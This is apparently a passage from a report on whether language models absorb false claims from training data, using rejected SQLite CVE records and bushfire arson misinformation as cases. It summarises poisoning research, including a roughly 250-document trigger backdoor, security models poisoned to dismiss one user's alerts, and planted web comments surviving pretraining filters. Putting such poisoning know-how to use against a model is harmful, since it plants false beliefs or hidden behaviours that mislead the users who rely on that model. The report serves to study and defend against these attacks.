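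True text therefore helped a lot, and the models presumably also drew on what they had learned before the experiment. A model has no earlier knowledge of an invented vulnerability, so it lacks that second protection. But familiarity did not always help, as the largest shifts were on common facts, with smaller shifts on specialised facts and those tied to a particular time. Churina and colleagues do not establish why.

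When all the statements were false, the models' preferences began to shift after about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 tokens per fact. That is hundreds of times less than Slocum and colleagues needed. But the models were smaller, the training text contained only these statements, and choosing between two answers is a much easier test than defending a claim in a debate. A document count from one experiment therefore can't serve as a general threshold.

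### Training on real misinformation

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used false text written by people. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text, then asked each copy for summaries and briefings about the fires.

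Copies trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The false posts were only 100 short passages, or 1.76% of the training text. But the training run was only 256,000 tokens long, and the same 100 passages would be a much smaller share of a web corpus.

Only seven of the 15 false answers gave 183. The others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half. In a follow-up experiment, models still learned the arson story from passages that gave the correct count of 24 but described the charges as arrests. Similarly, a later model trained on a false security record might fail to reproduce the CVE number but still describe a flaw that SQLite never had, and a search for the number would not find the error.

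Corrections can also leave damage that direct comparisons miss. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught a small model the wrong capitals of several countries, then trained it on the right ones. In direct comparisons, the model preferred the right capital 96.4 to 100% of the time. They then had a simple program pick the capital from eight cities, using only the model's yes-or-no answers. The program was right 10.8% of the time, slightly below chance, compared with 88.4% when it used copies of the model that had received the same corrections but never the false statements. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them, which is usually closer to how accidental errors appear on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

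### Text that labels a claim as false

A rejected vulnerability record may still contain the false description, along with a statement that it is wrong. Whether a model learns the description or the rejection therefore matters for security. Slocum and colleagues tested something similar by starting every training document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version of the warning also listed the false parts. The warnings weakened belief in obviously false claims but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones.

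The models understood the warnings. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, they pointed to the warning and said no, but training did not make use of that ability. One method that did work was to train the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that the false claim was true, though few web pages have that form. When the researchers later removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim.

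Red Hat's pages on the rejected SQLite records put the false description before the rejection, which is a less helpful order than in this experiment's documents. Language models learn by predicting each word from the words before it, so a model would learn the description before it reached the rejection. A record that gives only the reason for its rejection avoids this problem because it contains no false claim. The bushfire experiment is consistent with this, since posts that replaced the false statement with the true one produced few false answers.

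The comparison is limited because Slocum and colleagues used thousands of documents that argued for a claim under a brief warning, while a rejected record has a handful of copies. The corpus may also contain articles such as JFrog's, which explain at length why the claim is false. Nobody seems to have tested how much rebuttal of that kind is needed to outweigh the original.

Models are also bad at recalling that a source has been withdrawn. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models without search about 161 well-known retracted papers. The models said that a paper had not been retracted in 82 to 88% of cases. When they saw only the title and abstract, they made just 28 false reports of retraction among 34,070 sound papers. This suggests that "not retracted" is close to a default answer. The results don't show that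 the models believed what the papers claimed, but *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of an open model, OLMo 3 7B, confidently repeating an invalidated claim. A model without search would probably do no better with rejected CVE records, which get much less publicity than famous retractions.

### A few hundred documents and a trigger

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a small number of documents can be enough to implant a behaviour in a model. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 planted documents made models of every size produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, while 100 did not. The effect was as strong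 in the largest models, even though they had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

The experiment trained models to produce gibberish after a rare phrase. It did not test whether 250 web pages could teach any model a false claim. The models behaved normally without the phrase, and the gibberish asserted nothing true or false. For a model to learn a false claim, the claim has to show up in its answers to many different questions, without any special phrase, and often has to displace something the model has already learned. Gibberish after a rare phrase doesn't have to displace anything, because ordinary text hardly ever contains the phrase.

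The finding still weakens the argument that a few false pages must be harmless because they make up a tiny share of a corpus. This behaviour depended on the number of documents rather than their share. If the same held for false facts, larger corpora would offer no extra protection. However, further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar implanted behaviour.

### Experiments on security models

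No published experiment seems to have trained a model on false vulnerability records and then tested its beliefs about them. Ranade and colleagues corrupted a security database with false threat reports in 2021, but did not test what a language model learned from them. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) reports training two small models on skewed data so that they consistently dismissed genuine alerts about one user. A security team could easily miss this, because the models otherwise seemed to have improved. But the models learned a deliberately introduced bias in classifying alerts, not a false statement about the world.

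Evertz and colleagues tested whether models had memorised real security text. They took 100 code changes from PrimeVul, a public collection of vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, and gave seven models the first half of each developer's note about the change. None of the models completed any of the notes, even when a 75% overlap in words counted as a match. The models did equally badly with 100 functions from the same collection.

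This somewhat supports Tay's view that rare errors seldom survive training. If models can't reproduce real notes from well-known projects, they are unlikely to reproduce an invented note from an obscure one. However, a model can retain information about a flaw without being able to reproduce the developer's exact words. Evertz and colleagues also found no trace of the projects' code repositories in the Common Crawl archives used for GPT-3, and concluded that the models had probably never trained on this text. If so, the result is weak evidence about what models retain from training.

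### From the laboratory to a web corpus

Documents containing a false claim made up half of the training documents in the main experiments by Slocum and colleagues. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 10,000 such documents would account for 0.00005% of the text. The false description of CVE-2026-51302 reached at least four vulnerability databases, and the Canberra Times article that cited EY's report appeared in more than 60 newspapers. Both numbers are far below the 2,000 to 10,000 documents at which beliefs usually formed, and removing duplicates would reduce them further.

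Accidental errors are also less consistent than the documents in these experiments. EY's report used its $200 billion figure for two things, and the false SQLite record received four different severity scores. Consistency was one of the strongest influences on belief, so such contradictions should make an error harder to learn.

Text must also survive collection and filtering before it can affect a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate how much planted text survives. They conclude that comments on public web pages are a feasible route into training data. They studied deliberate attacks, but the filters that let planted comments through would probably also let honest mistakes through.

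These results suggest that a later model is unlikely to learn a single invented CVE number as fact. It is more likely to learn the claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks, because that claim is short, plausible and easy to restate, and several outlets repeated it in their own words.
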